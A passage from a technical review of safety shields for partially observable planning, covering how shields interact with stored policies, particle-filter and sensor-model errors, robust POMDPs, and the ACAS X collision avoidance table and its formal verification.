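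The safety layer and the information-seeking controller can also block each other. In one run, the robot's belief split into two groups of particles, and the reference controller's chosen direction would have taken many of them through the forbidden region. The safety layer prevented the move, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues resolved the conflict by switching to the most informative direction whenever the robot had gained no information for a second. This worked in their example, but they do not prove that it always will.

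Vahs and colleagues also ran the system on a robot that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The system used 8,000 particles, and ran the safety layer 50 times per second and the information-seeking controller ten times per second. In one run, the robot bumped into the top wall to narrow its belief, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped into the wall again before reaching its goal. They describe individual hardware runs but do not give a success rate.

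None of these experiments used a stored point-based policy. The safety layer needs only a proposed control and a set of particles, so it could correct such a policy if an engineer translated each stored action into a continuous control.

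## How a safety layer changes the behaviour of the stored policy

A safety layer can filter the actions of any policy, but the solver computed the stored policy's values without the layer. The effect depends on which actions the layer blocks. At the door, one layer reduces the robot's expected reward by 0.02, while another can keep it looking forever.

### One decision with a safety layer

With a safety layer in place, each decision cycle has four steps.

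1. The robot updates its belief with the latest reading.
2. The layer computes the allowed actions.
3. The robot ranks these actions by one-step lookahead on the stored values.
4. The robot takes the highest-ranked action, and the new reading starts the next cycle.

Written as a formula, the robot takes

a = argmax over a in A_safe(b) of Q(b, a)

where A_safe(b) is the set of allowed actions and Q is the lookahead value. At a lead of three, for example, a limit of 0.001 per decision removes "go" from this set, so the robot looks again. If the layer uses belief supports, it tracks the support alongside the belief.

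The layer should use the same history as the policy. One of the shields that Scarbro and Mangal tested for comparison has no memory and computes the probability of each state from the latest observation alone, as if all states had been equally likely beforehand. At the door, such a shield would compute a 10% probability of a blockage after every clear reading, however many came before. With a limit of 0.001, it would never allow the robot to go.

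### Values that count on a blocked action

The stored value of looking is high because the robot can go through the door later. With a limit of 0.001, it still can, after just one more clear reading than planned. A shield based on belief supports never allows "go" at this door, but the stored values do not change.

The best policy under that shield is to detour at once, for a reward of 2. A robot that ranks the allowed actions by their stored values looks instead, because looking appears to be worth 2.73 at the even belief. The apparent value of looking is 8.59 at a lead of three and approaches 9 at higher leads, because each look reduces the reward by 1 and seems to lead to a reward of nearly 10. The robot therefore keeps looking until blocked readings outnumber clear ones. At a clear door, this never happens in eight out of nine runs. Half of all doors are clear, so in 44% of runs the robot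 looks forever, losing 1 reward each time.

Running the solver for longer would not help. Smith and Simmons show that one-step lookahead on any value function has low regret if the values are accurate enough. For this result to apply with a layer in place, the stored values have to be close to the best values achievable under the layer. At high leads the stored value is almost 10 and the achievable value is 2, and even a perfect solver would leave this gap.

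The earlier theorem on shields and goals requires a fair policy, one that keeps trying every allowed action. An engineer can make the stored policy fair by having the robot choose at random among the allowed actions 10% of the time. The robot then detours with a probability of 0.05 at each decision where it would otherwise look. Every run now ends, but in a run where clear readings keep accumulating, the robot looks 19 times on average before detouring. Its average total in such a run is 2 − 19 = −17, compared with 2 if it had detoured immediately.

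### Actions the solver had stopped exploring

Blocking the preferred action also sends the agent to beliefs that the solver is unlikely to have sampled much. SARSOP stops exploring an action once it has proved that action inferior, and Bhustali and colleagues warned that a SARSOP policy may choose badly at such beliefs.

Suppose a robot has three routes, worth 10, 8 and 6. The solver stops exploring the second route once it has proved that the route is worth at most 9. By then, the best stored plan for the second route might be worth only 3, while the best stored plan for the third is worth 5. Without a safety layer, this makes no difference, because the robot takes the first route. If the layer blocks the first route, the robot takes the third and gives up at least 2 compared with the second route's value of 8.

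The stored values can therefore be too low where the solver did not look for good plans and too high where the plans it found rely on actions that the layer will block. Because the errors go in both directions, an engineer cannot correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed margin.

### When no allowed action remains

A safety layer that checks only the next step can lead to a dead end. The robot on the slope reached one when it started down, because after that it could only roll through the doorway.

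Looking further ahead does not always prevent this if the layer uses a probability limit. Suppose the door at the bottom is blocked with probability 0.0005 and the limit is 0.001. The layer allows the robot to go down because the total risk is within the limit. On the slope, the robot's sensor then gives a blocked reading, which raises the probability to 0.0045. Rolling on now exceeds the limit, but the layer has to allow it because the robot has no other action.

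A complete winning region rules out dead ends for a hard constraint. Ajdarów and colleagues prove a related result for agents with limited fuel or charge: a safe policy that reaches the goal exists exactly when their shield allows at least one action at the start. An engineer can therefore check before deployment whether the task is possible. This computation takes time exponential in the number of states.

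### Solving again with only the allowed actions

The most direct remedy is to give the solver the same restrictions as the agent. For a support-based shield, this requires three changes to the point-based backup.

1. At a sampled belief, consider only the actions that the shield allows for its support.
2. Store that support with the new alpha-vector.
3. Use the vector, both in later backups and at run time, only at beliefs whose support is contained in the stored one.

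The third change is necessary because a plan that is safe at one belief may be unsafe at another. At the door, the vector for going, (10, −1,000), has the support {clear}, so the robot may use it only if it has ruled out a blockage. The vector for detouring has the support {clear, blocked}, so the robot may always use it. Looking first now has a value of −1 + 2 = 1, and the robot detours at once.

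A plan that is safe from a set of possible states is also safe from any subset of it, so the new values describe plans that the agent can carry out. Like the valid backups of Wang and colleagues, the method accepts only continuations that meet the safety requirement. The solver has to sample beliefs that the agent can reach with the allowed actions, since the old sample may miss them.

Other layers are harder to build in. If the layer limits the probability of harm, a vector that is allowed at a lead of four may be forbidden at a lead of three, although both beliefs have the same support. If the layer uses a risk budget, the allowed actions also depend on the remaining budget, so the solver must sample pairs of beliefs and budgets. Any later change to the layer requires solving the problem again.

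Solving again does not always prevent endless loops either. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of only 20. If the only exit carries an immediate penalty of 30, the optimal policy is to stay in the loop. An engineer who needs the agent to finish has to add that as a separate requirement.

### Searching within the allowed actions

An agent can instead search several steps ahead from its current belief, applying the layer at every step and using the stored values only at the end. At the door, a search eight steps deep is enough to stop the robot from looking forever. Eight looks reduce the total value by 8, and the stored value after them is always below 10, so looking is worth less than the detour, which is worth 2. A shorter search can still overestimate the value of looking because it uses the misleading stored values after fewer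 looks.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* makes the same point about online planners, which can produce a suboptimal plan if they don't account for later safety checks. However, the search takes time at every decision, and the number of branches grows quickly with search depth.

The safety layer, or shield, can also be computed at run time. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, do this for models whose state the agent can see. While the agent carries out one task, such as driving along a corridor, their program models what could happen within a fixed number of steps after the next decision. It computes the lowest probability of harm for each available task and blocks those that are too risky compared with the safest one. The program examines only the decisions that the agent reaches,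 so it does not have to store a shield for the whole model.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The program never blocks the safest task, so at least one task always remains available, but that task may still be dangerous. The calculation leaves out harm beyond the fixed number of steps. For a POMDP, the program would also have to track the beliefs that each observation could produce.

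### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller is a simple policy that an engineer has already proved safe when started in certain situations. The stored policy may act as long as the backup can still take over safely afterwards. In model predictive shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues attribute to Li and others, a program checks at each state whether the optimal policy will remain safe and, if not, switches to a policy known to be safe.

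For a hard constraint in a POMDP, the layer allows an action only if, after every possible observation, the new belief support is one from which the backup policy is known to be safe. An agent that starts in such a support never reaches a dead end, because every allowed action leads to another such support and the backup policy's next action is always allowed.

A backup that reaches the goal can also end a loop. At the door, the backup is to take the detour. If the robot uses the old stored values under the support-based shield but must switch to the backup after ten looks, every run ends, with an average reward of −3.14. This is much better than looking forever but worse than the 2 the robot would earn with a newly solved policy. The backup guarantees safety and completion even if the stored values are wrong, but it doesn't correct the decisions the robot makes before the switch.

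### The experiments of Sheng, Parker and Feng

The closest experimental evidence on the difference between these designs comes from online planning. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added support-based shields to POMCP, a planner that represents the belief with particles and builds a search tree of possible actions and observations.

1. Draw a state from the particles at the root of the tree.
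2. Move down the tree, choosing at each history h the action a with the highest V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)). V is the average return so far, N counts visits, and the constant c controls how often the planner tries neglected actions. Beyond the edge of the tree, choose actions by a simple rule, typically at random.
3. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

In the experiments, the planner ran 40,000 simulations for each decision, with a depth of 200 steps and 10,000 initial particles.

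Sheng and colleagues compared two ways of using the shield. In the first, the program checks where each current action could lead before the search begins, and removes unsafe actions from the root of the tree. The simulations may still take forbidden actions later. In the second, the program also filters actions during the search. Whenever a simulated action leads to a set of possible states outside the winning region, the program removes that action from the tree at that point. Both methods depend on the particles including the dangerous states.

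In one example, a robot moves on a 6 × 6 grid, where each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot might be in either of two neighbouring cells, and an obstacle lies two cells east of one of them. Moving east could therefore cause a collision, so the shield blocks that move. Without a shield, POMCP drove the robot into this obstacle.

They also built two kinds of shield. A centralised shield uses one winning region for the whole model. A factored shield divides the model into parts, such as rooms, and works backwards from the room with the goal. The safe entry points to that room become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on. The factored region can be smaller than the centralised one. In one example, the factored method misses the only safe route from a cell, which leads back through the room that the robot has just left.

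The tests covered nine models. In the obstacle problems, a robot crosses a grid. In the refuelling problems, it must also avoid running out of energy, and in the rock problems, it must never sample a dangerous rock. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the target and −1 for most actions. The table gives average returns over ten runs and, for the planner without a shield, the number of unsafe states per run. "Current" means the shield filters only the current action, and "search" means it filters actions inside the search.

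| Model | States | Unsafe states, no shield | No shield | Centralised, current | Centralised, search | Factored, current | Factored, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 929.9 | 968.1 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
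| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | Timed out | Timed out | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks(6,3) | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | Timed out | Timed out | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | Timed out | Timed out | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No run with a shield entered an unsafe state, but ten runs per setting are weak statistical evidence on their own, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof. The program could compute a centralised shield within the one-hour limit for six of the nine models and a factored shield for all of them. The unshielded planner was also only lightly penalised for unsafe actions, losing 5 for hitting an obstacle and 20 for sampling a dangerous rock.

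Filtering inside the search gave a higher average return than filtering only the current action in all 15 comparisons. One run that misses the target lowers a ten-run average by about 100, so the small differences in the obstacle problems may be due to chance, but the difference on Refuel(9,6) is far too large for that. With the centralised shield, the return was −261.6 when the shield filtered only the current action and 904.5 when it filtered inside the search, compared with 741.9 without a shield. The negative return suggests that the robot rarely or never reached the target and spent most of its time moving and refuelling. Its simulations probably favoured routes that the shield blocked when the robot tried to follow them.

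Sheng and colleagues call the extra planning time negligible, which is fair for some models but not all. On Rocks(6,3), the centralised shield doubled the time per decision from 0.16 to about 0.33 seconds. On Refuel(12,8), filtering inside the search reduced the time from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds because the planner had fewer branches to explore.

A stored policy behind a run-time shield resembles the version of POMCP that filters only the current action. In both cases, the estimates of future reward include actions that the shield will later block. However, the experiments used POMCP rather than a stored policy, and POMCP makes new estimates from the current belief at every decision. A stored policy's values are fixed and may be poor at an unexpected belief, but a good offline solver can produce more accurate values than a limited number of random simulations.

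There appears to be no published test of such a shield on a stored point-based policy. Newer studies use other kinds of controller. Scarbro and Mangal shielded learned controllers in 2026. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, also from 2026, again uses POMCP and puts the safety information inside the search. Its planner stores the exact belief support at each tree node and continues a simulation until it reaches either the maximum depth or a support from which success is certain. If a simulation stopped as soon as a single particle looked safe, the planner could undervalue beliefs from which further actions would improve the chance of success.

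### ACAS X: a stored table with run-time costs

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a large practical example of a system with a policy that engineers compute in advance and adjust at run time. It gives pilots instructions to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses fixed rules written by experts.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a system that looks up advisories in a stored table of about 300 megabytes. A computer produces the table by using dynamic programming to solve a model with about ten million states, which assigns a large penalty to near collisions and small penalties to alerts and changes of direction. On board, the system updates a probability distribution over the aircraft's positions and speeds every second and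 uses it to find the best advisory in the table.

This table comes from dynamic programming rather than a point-based solver. Dynamic programming computes the cost of each advisory in each state as if the state were known, and the system then averages these costs using its current probability distribution over states. A point-based solver would also account for what the agent might learn from later observations.

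Before choosing an advisory, ACAS X adds run-time costs for factors the table leaves out. Near the ground, for example, an infinite cost rules out "descend". Other costs make two equipped aircraft choose opposite directions. In the developers' simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft, the ratio of the risk of a near collision to the risk with neither aircraft equipped was 0.049 without coordination, 0.011 with a basic coordination rule and 0.0033 with all the run-time costs.

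The developers also had a problem with stored values that depend on a blocked action. The table's costs are calculated as if coordination will not restrict later advisories. When a message from another aircraft forced the system to reverse its advice, "clear of conflict" could have a lower cost in the table than the reversed advisory, and the system could stop warning the pilot too early. The developers added another run-time cost to prevent this.

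A correction that lowers the risk in one situation can raise it in another. One of the run-time penalties discourages quick reversals, which lowered the risk when both pilots followed their advisories. When the pilot of the aircraft that had to give way ignored them, the risk ratio was 0.029 with this penalty and 0.025 without it.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table itself. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a given advisory prevents a near collision, and proved the formula correct with a theorem prover. They then compared it with the table at all 648.6 billion grid points.

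With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice could lead to a near collision even though another advisory would have been provably safe. In one of these cases, found with no pilot delay, an aircraft was climbing and would have safely crossed the altitude of a descending intruder. The table advised "do not climb", which put the two aircraft on a collision course about 20 seconds later. An inaccurate estimate of the time until they met caused the problem, and the developers began to correct it.

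The calculation behind the 2.3% gave every grid point the same weight, however rarely aircraft reach it, so the figure is not an accident rate. The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, that the intruder flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows one advisory forever. In many of the cases, ACAS X would have changed its advice in time. The check could also have missed dangers, because it left out the run-time costs and the situations between grid points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later treated the encounter as a game between the aircraft and criticised earlier analyses for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres.

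Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X with its developers:

- Compute the table again with a prohibitive cost for advisories outside the safe regions.
- Check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe.
- Add the safe regions as another run-time cost.

The first option amounts to solving the POMDP again with the layer in place. The second gives strong guarantees if the model is right, but it adds a component to the system. The third fits most easily into the existing design, but the engineers would have to choose the size of the cost and test how it interacts with the other costs.

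Regulators have since approved ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, reported that US operating rules allowed it but that nobody had yet applied for certification under the existing equipment standard. A European Union regulation (2025) allows airlines to use it instead of the older system, and FlightGlobal reported that the change took effect on 10 March. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that commercial aircraft now carry it, but names no airline.

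## When the belief or the model behind the safety layer is wrong

Most safety layers compute their checks from a model and a belief. If either is wrong, a layer can allow a dangerous action even if its code is correct. Layers differ in which errors they can withstand.

| Safety layer | What the model must contain | What the belief must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-support shield that only prevents harm | Every transition and observation that can occur, and possibly some that can't | Every state that is still possible |
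| Belief-support shield that also ensures a goal | Exactly the transitions and observations that can occur | Exactly the states that are still possible |
| Threshold, risk budget or chance-constrained planner | The correct probabilities | The correct probability of each dangerous state |
| Threshold on a learned risk estimate | No explicit model, but the training runs must resemble real use | No belief |
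| Barrier function with conformal prediction | The correct probabilities for motion and measurements | Particles from the same distribution as the true state |

A certified finite-state controller needs the correct probabilities but no belief. In every case, the engineer must have listed all the forbidden states.

### Particles can lose a dangerous state

Updating an exact belief takes too long in very large models, so many planners approximate it with a set of particles. A standard particle filter updates these particles after each action and observation.

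1. Pick a particle at random from the current set and draw its next state from the motion model.
2. Give the new state a weight equal to the probability of the received observation in that state.
3. After repeating this many times, draw the new set from the weighted states, with heavier ones more likely to be chosen.

A state with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of being absent from a set of 1,000 independent particles. With 10,000 particles, that chance falls to about one in 22,000, but a state with probability 0.0001 still has a 37% chance of being absent.

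At the door, a filter with 1,000 particles starts with about 500 that represent the door as blocked. On average, about 100 of these remain after one clear reading, 12 after two and 1.4 after three. If the particles were independent draws from the belief after three clear readings, there would be a 25% chance that none represented a blocked door. The door never changes, so once no such particles remain, the filter cannot recover that state. Even after ten blocked readings in a row, every particle would still represent the door as clear, and a safety layer that used these particles would compute a collision risk of zero.

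A belief-support shield should never let the robot go through this door. But if the shield treats the particles as the support, it allows "go" as soon as no "blocked" particles remain. The hard constraint then acts as a risk threshold of very roughly one divided by the number of particles.

Sheng and colleagues, who ran their shields on particles, acknowledge that approximate beliefs "might overlook unsafe states", but argue that a large enough set of particles can still offer safety guarantees. The number needed depends on how improbable the rarest dangerous state is.

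Their planner can miss dangers in two other ways. First, it samples the results of an action from a simulator. If the robot is within reach of an obstacle in only one particle, and would hit the obstacle with probability 0.2, one draw from that particle misses the danger 80% of the time. Second, the planner takes its next set of particles from the simulations that produced the observation the robot actually receives. If that observation had a probability of 0.001, only about 40 of 40,000 simulations produce it, so the next set has only about 40 particles unless the planner adds more. A state that now has a probability of 0.05 is missing from 40 independent particles 13% of the time. The set is therefore smallest just after a rare alarm, when the robot most needs an accurate belief.

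Planners still use particles. The one in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) draws them without regard to the observations and weights each by the product of the observation probabilities along its path. With this method, about half the particles at the door would still have the state "blocked" after any number of clear readings, though their weights would keep shrinking. A state with an initial probability of 0.001 could still be missing from the initial particles.

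An older remedy is to keep more particles in states where a mistake would do more harm. Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, draw particles in proportion to r(s) · b(s) instead of b(s). The risk r(s) is the extra future penalty for losing track of state s. To calculate it, they assume that a controller with a good state estimate takes the best action, while one with a poor estimate takes a mixture of random and worst-possible actions. If r were 1,000 for a blocked door and 1 for a clear one, about 58% of the particles at a lead of three would represent a blocked door. A safety layer that needs the probabilities would have to divide out r(s).

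Thrun and colleagues tested the filter with data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where some areas were off limits because the robot might hurt someone. The robot suddenly lost track of its position, and a simple planner acted on the most likely position. The planner broke the safety limits 57 times on average with the new filter and 96 times with a standard one. In a simulation of wheel faults on a rover, the standard filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the new one made almost none with 1,000. Thrun and colleagues had tuned the rover's cost function by hand.

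Particles can also supply the belief for a stored policy. *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for POMDPs* (2001, online edition 2013) bounds how much decision quality such a policy loses with a given number of particles. These bounds are limited in the same way as those of point-based solvers, because a rare forbidden state may contribute little to the expected loss.

A belief-support shield can avoid sampling by tracking the exact support, which takes one bit per state. Even the patrol problem, with 13,021 states, needs less than two kilobytes. An update removes a state only if the model rules it out. An agent can therefore plan with particles and still give its shield the exact support, if the program can list the states.

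The program should compute this support directly from the possible transitions and observations. If it instead checks which stored probabilities are above zero, rounding can remove a state. In single-precision arithmetic, the probability of a blocked door rounds to zero after about 50 clear readings in a row.

### A sensor that is less accurate than its model

Tracking the belief exactly doesn't help if the probabilities in the model are wrong. Suppose the robot's readings are right 80% of the time, but the figure in its model is 90%. Each clear reading should multiply the odds that the door is clear by four, but the robot multiplies them by nine. When clear readings outnumber blocked readings by three, the robot computes a 1 in 730 probability that the door is blocked, while the correct probability is 1 in 65.

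The table shows results for the original robot, which goes at a lead of three, and for the same robot with a limit of 0.001 per decision, which makes it wait for a lead of four.

| | If readings are right 90% of the time | If readings are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk without the limit | 1 in 1,640 | 1 in 170 |
| Average reward without the limit | 2.73 | −3.35 |
| Collision risk with the limit | 1 in 14,800 | 1 in 682 |
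| Average reward with the limit | 2.71 | 0.42 |

The safety layer still reduces the risk, but it no longer enforces its limit. When it allows the robot to go, the door is blocked with probability 1 in 257, almost four times the limit. In both cases, the robot would do better to detour at once and earn 2.

Errors that persist from one reading to the next are worse. Suppose the readings are right 90% of the time, but every error comes from dirt that stays on the lens for the whole run. If the first reading is wrong, so are all the others. Readings after the first therefore add no information, and the probability of a blocked door stays at 1 in 10 however many clear readings the robot gets. The robot still computes a probability of 1 in 730 at a lead of three and goes, so it collides in 5% of runs.

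Even a rare fault of this kind matters. Suppose 1% of sensors always read "clear" and the rest make independent errors 10% of the time. After three clear readings in a row, the door is blocked with probability 1.5%, but going is worthwhile only if this probability is below 0.79%. Further clear readings do not lower it, because a longer unbroken series also makes it more likely that the sensor is stuck.

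An engineer can handle this by making the sensor's condition part of the hidden state, so that the belief accounts for the fault correctly. A single blocked reading would then prove that the sensor is not stuck, and a lead of three would again mean a probability of 1 in 730. But this doubles the number of states in the model, and the engineer has to think of the fault in advance.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) found that rules written by an expert improved a planner's performance when its parameters were imprecise. But such rules can still fail if they depend on a wrong belief. For example, a rule might allow a robot to drive fast only if the path is probably clear. That probability comes from the belief, so if the belief is wrong, the rule may let the robot drive fast when the path is not clear.

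None of these errors affects the belief-support shield at the door, because it does not use the probabilities.

### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Engineers often don't know exactly how inaccurate a sensor model is. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a finished policy and computes the largest error in the sensor model that the policy can tolerate. The paper suggests this kind of analysis for systems such as ACAS Xu, which is related to the collision avoidance system described earlier.

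Let O be the observation model used for planning and O′ the real one. An error of size δ means that no observation probability differs by more than δ:

|O′(s′, a, o) − O(s′, a, o)| ≤ δ for every s′, a and o

The real probabilities must still add up to one, and an observation that the original model rules out must remain impossible. The designer chooses L, the largest acceptable loss of expected reward. The task is to find the largest δ for which the loss stays within L under every model O′ that satisfies these conditions.

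Kraske and colleagues study two versions of the problem. In the "sticky" version, one wrong observation model applies for the whole run, while in the "non-sticky" version the error may also depend on the history. Their algorithm, Robust Interval Search, uses the same outer steps for both.

1. Express the policy as a finite-state controller and compute its value with the original model.
2. Choose a δ halfway between the largest value known to be acceptable and the smallest known to be too large.
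3. Compute the controller's lowest value over all observation models within δ of the original.
4. Replace one end of the interval, depending on whether the loss exceeds L, and repeat.

This works because a larger δ only adds models to the set, so the worst value never improves. About 24 rounds are enough to find δ to within one ten-millionth.

The third step is harder in the sticky version. Kraske and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that measures the size and then the texture of sand before deciding whether to cross it. The rover can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but it would get stuck in sand that is large and angular. It would enter that sand if it correctly measured "large" and then wrongly measured "smooth", or if it wrongly measured "small" and then correctly measured "angular". A single sensor model cannot make both "smooth" and "angular" more likely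 for the same sand, but errors that depend on the history can. With δ = 0.1, the policy's worst value is 0.852 in the sticky version and 0.847 in the non-sticky one.

The non-sticky version therefore gives a cautious answer to the sticky one, and it is much easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that the errors need to depend only on the controller's current node, not on the full history, so the calculation takes polynomial time. The sticky version has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. In the experiments, the non-sticky algorithm analysed a rock-sampling policy for 16,385 states in 31 minutes. The sticky algorithm took about three and a half hours for 6,273 states and ran out of memory on a tiger problem with only 14 states.

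This study directly concerns stored point-based policies, since Kraske and colleagues built most of the controllers from SARSOP's output. For each percentage listed, the table gives the largest δ that keeps the loss within that percentage of the policy's original value.

| Problem | Loss of at most 5% | Loss of at most 25% | Loss of at most 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
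| Feeding a baby that may be hungry | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | Any error |

In the tiger problem, a change of less than five percentage points can remove 85% of the policy's value, while even the most misleading sensor in the rock-sampling problem removes at most 35%.

Two policies with similar performance can also differ in how much error they tolerate. In a factory example, one policy relies on an inspection machine that is 99% accurate, and the other was designed for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts about one in 100 faulty parts with its own machine. The second policy tolerates a much larger measurement error before it accepts too high a share of faulty parts.

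An engineer can apply the same idea to a limit on harm. Suppose the collision risk at the door must stay below 1 in 1,000. The policy that goes at a lead of three exceeds this limit once the rate of false clear readings rises from 10% to about 11.7%. The policy that waits for a lead of four stays within the limit up to a rate of about 18.4%. Waiting for the extra clear reading reduces the reward very little and makes the policy far less dependent on the sensor model.

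The analysis does not cover errors in the transition model. It also cannot test a hard constraint against observations that the engineer wrongly considered impossible, because it still assigns them zero probability.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

If engineers know roughly how large the errors in the model's probabilities may be, they can account for them when they compute the policy. They can use a robust POMDP, which replaces each uncertain probability with an interval, and search for the policy with the best worst-case result over those intervals.

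Suppose the readings at the door are right between 80% and 90% of the time. In the worst case, looking first is worth at most 1.11, so the robust policy is to detour immediately for a reward of 2. This policy gives up 0.73 if the readings are right 90% of the time, but avoids the original policy's average reward of −3.35 if they are right only 80% of the time.

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) compute robust policies for larger problems by alternating between finding a policy and finding the model under which it performs worst.

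1. Pick any model within the intervals and compute an approximate policy for it.
2. Train a recurrent neural network to imitate this policy, and group the network's memory states to obtain a finite-state controller.
3. Calculate the controller's worst expected cost over all the intervals.
4. Use a linear program to find a single model that is particularly bad for this controller, and return to the first step with that model.

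The program keeps the controller with the lowest worst-case cost. The neural network is not guaranteed to improve from one round to the next, but the third step gives a valid upper bound on each controller's expected cost if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. This bound is conservative because the calculation lets the probabilities vary with the controller's memory.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems. In one, on aircraft collision avoidance, the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the intruder changes direction could each be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The method's median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the approach in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020). Even a policy that saw the state could not have a worst-case cost below 94.2. The older approach did better in one of the other problems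 when its controller had only three memory nodes. In another problem, controllers trained on a single fixed model sometimes did as well as the robust ones.

These guarantees limit expected cost, so they do not by themselves enforce a hard constraint. The engineer could instead use the third step to calculate a controller's worst-case collision probability. The intervals never include zero, so every model in the set has the same possible transitions, and a single belief-support shield is valid for all of them.

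### Models with more transitions than the real system

If a shield only has to prevent harm, an engineer who isn't sure whether a transition can occur can include it anyway. The theorem of Carr and colleagues requires only that the shield's model contain every real transition:

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

Let P be the real transition model and P′ the shield's model. Transitions that are in P′ but not in P can only add states to the tracked support, so the support always contains the true state. The theorem also covers unlikely sensor errors if the engineer includes the latest reading in the state. If P′ omits a real transition, there is generally no such guarantee.

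However, the extra caution can make the shield block safe actions. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one cell at a time, but its model also allows it to slip one cell further. After ten moves without an informative observation, the belief support contains 11 cells. The shield must then block any action that would be dangerous in even one of them, although the real robot never slips. With enough extra transitions, the winning region may be empty.

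In the door example, the model assumes that the sensor never gives a false clear reading, and the engineer can keep or drop that assumption. Dropping it lowers the average reward under the shield from 4.60 to 2. If the engineer keeps it and 1% of blocked doors do give a clear reading, the robot collides in one run out of 200 and its average reward is −0.41.

The exact support can reveal some transitions and observations missing from the model. If no state in the support could have led to the latest observation, the updated support is empty. Provided that the initial support was correct, this proves that the model is incomplete, and the agent can switch to a backup controller. The test does not catch every omission. For example, a false clear reading at the door would remove "blocked" from the support without emptying it. An empty particle set is weaker evidence of an incomplete model, because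 the particles may have lost the correct state by chance.

### What conformal prediction assumes

Conformal prediction does not assume a particular form for the probability distribution, but the lemma that Vahs and colleagues use requires the new value and the calibration values to be independent draws from the same distribution. Recorded runs used for calibration must therefore come from the same conditions in which the system will be used.

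In the belief control barrier function of Vahs and colleagues, the particles supply the calibration values, so the true state must behave like another draw from the agent's belief. Suppose such a layer checks the decision to go through the door, with a risk limit of 1%. At a lead of three, the door is blocked in about 0.14% of the particles. The layer may ignore the least safe 1% of particles, so it allows the robot to go. If the readings are right only 80% of the time, the actual risk is 1.5%. Adding particles would not correct this, because they would all come from the same wrong belief.

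The particles may not be independent either, because a filter can copy one high-weight particle many times when it resamples. If 2,000 particles are copies of only 50 states, they contain no more information than those 50 states, but a risk limit of 1% requires 99 independent samples.
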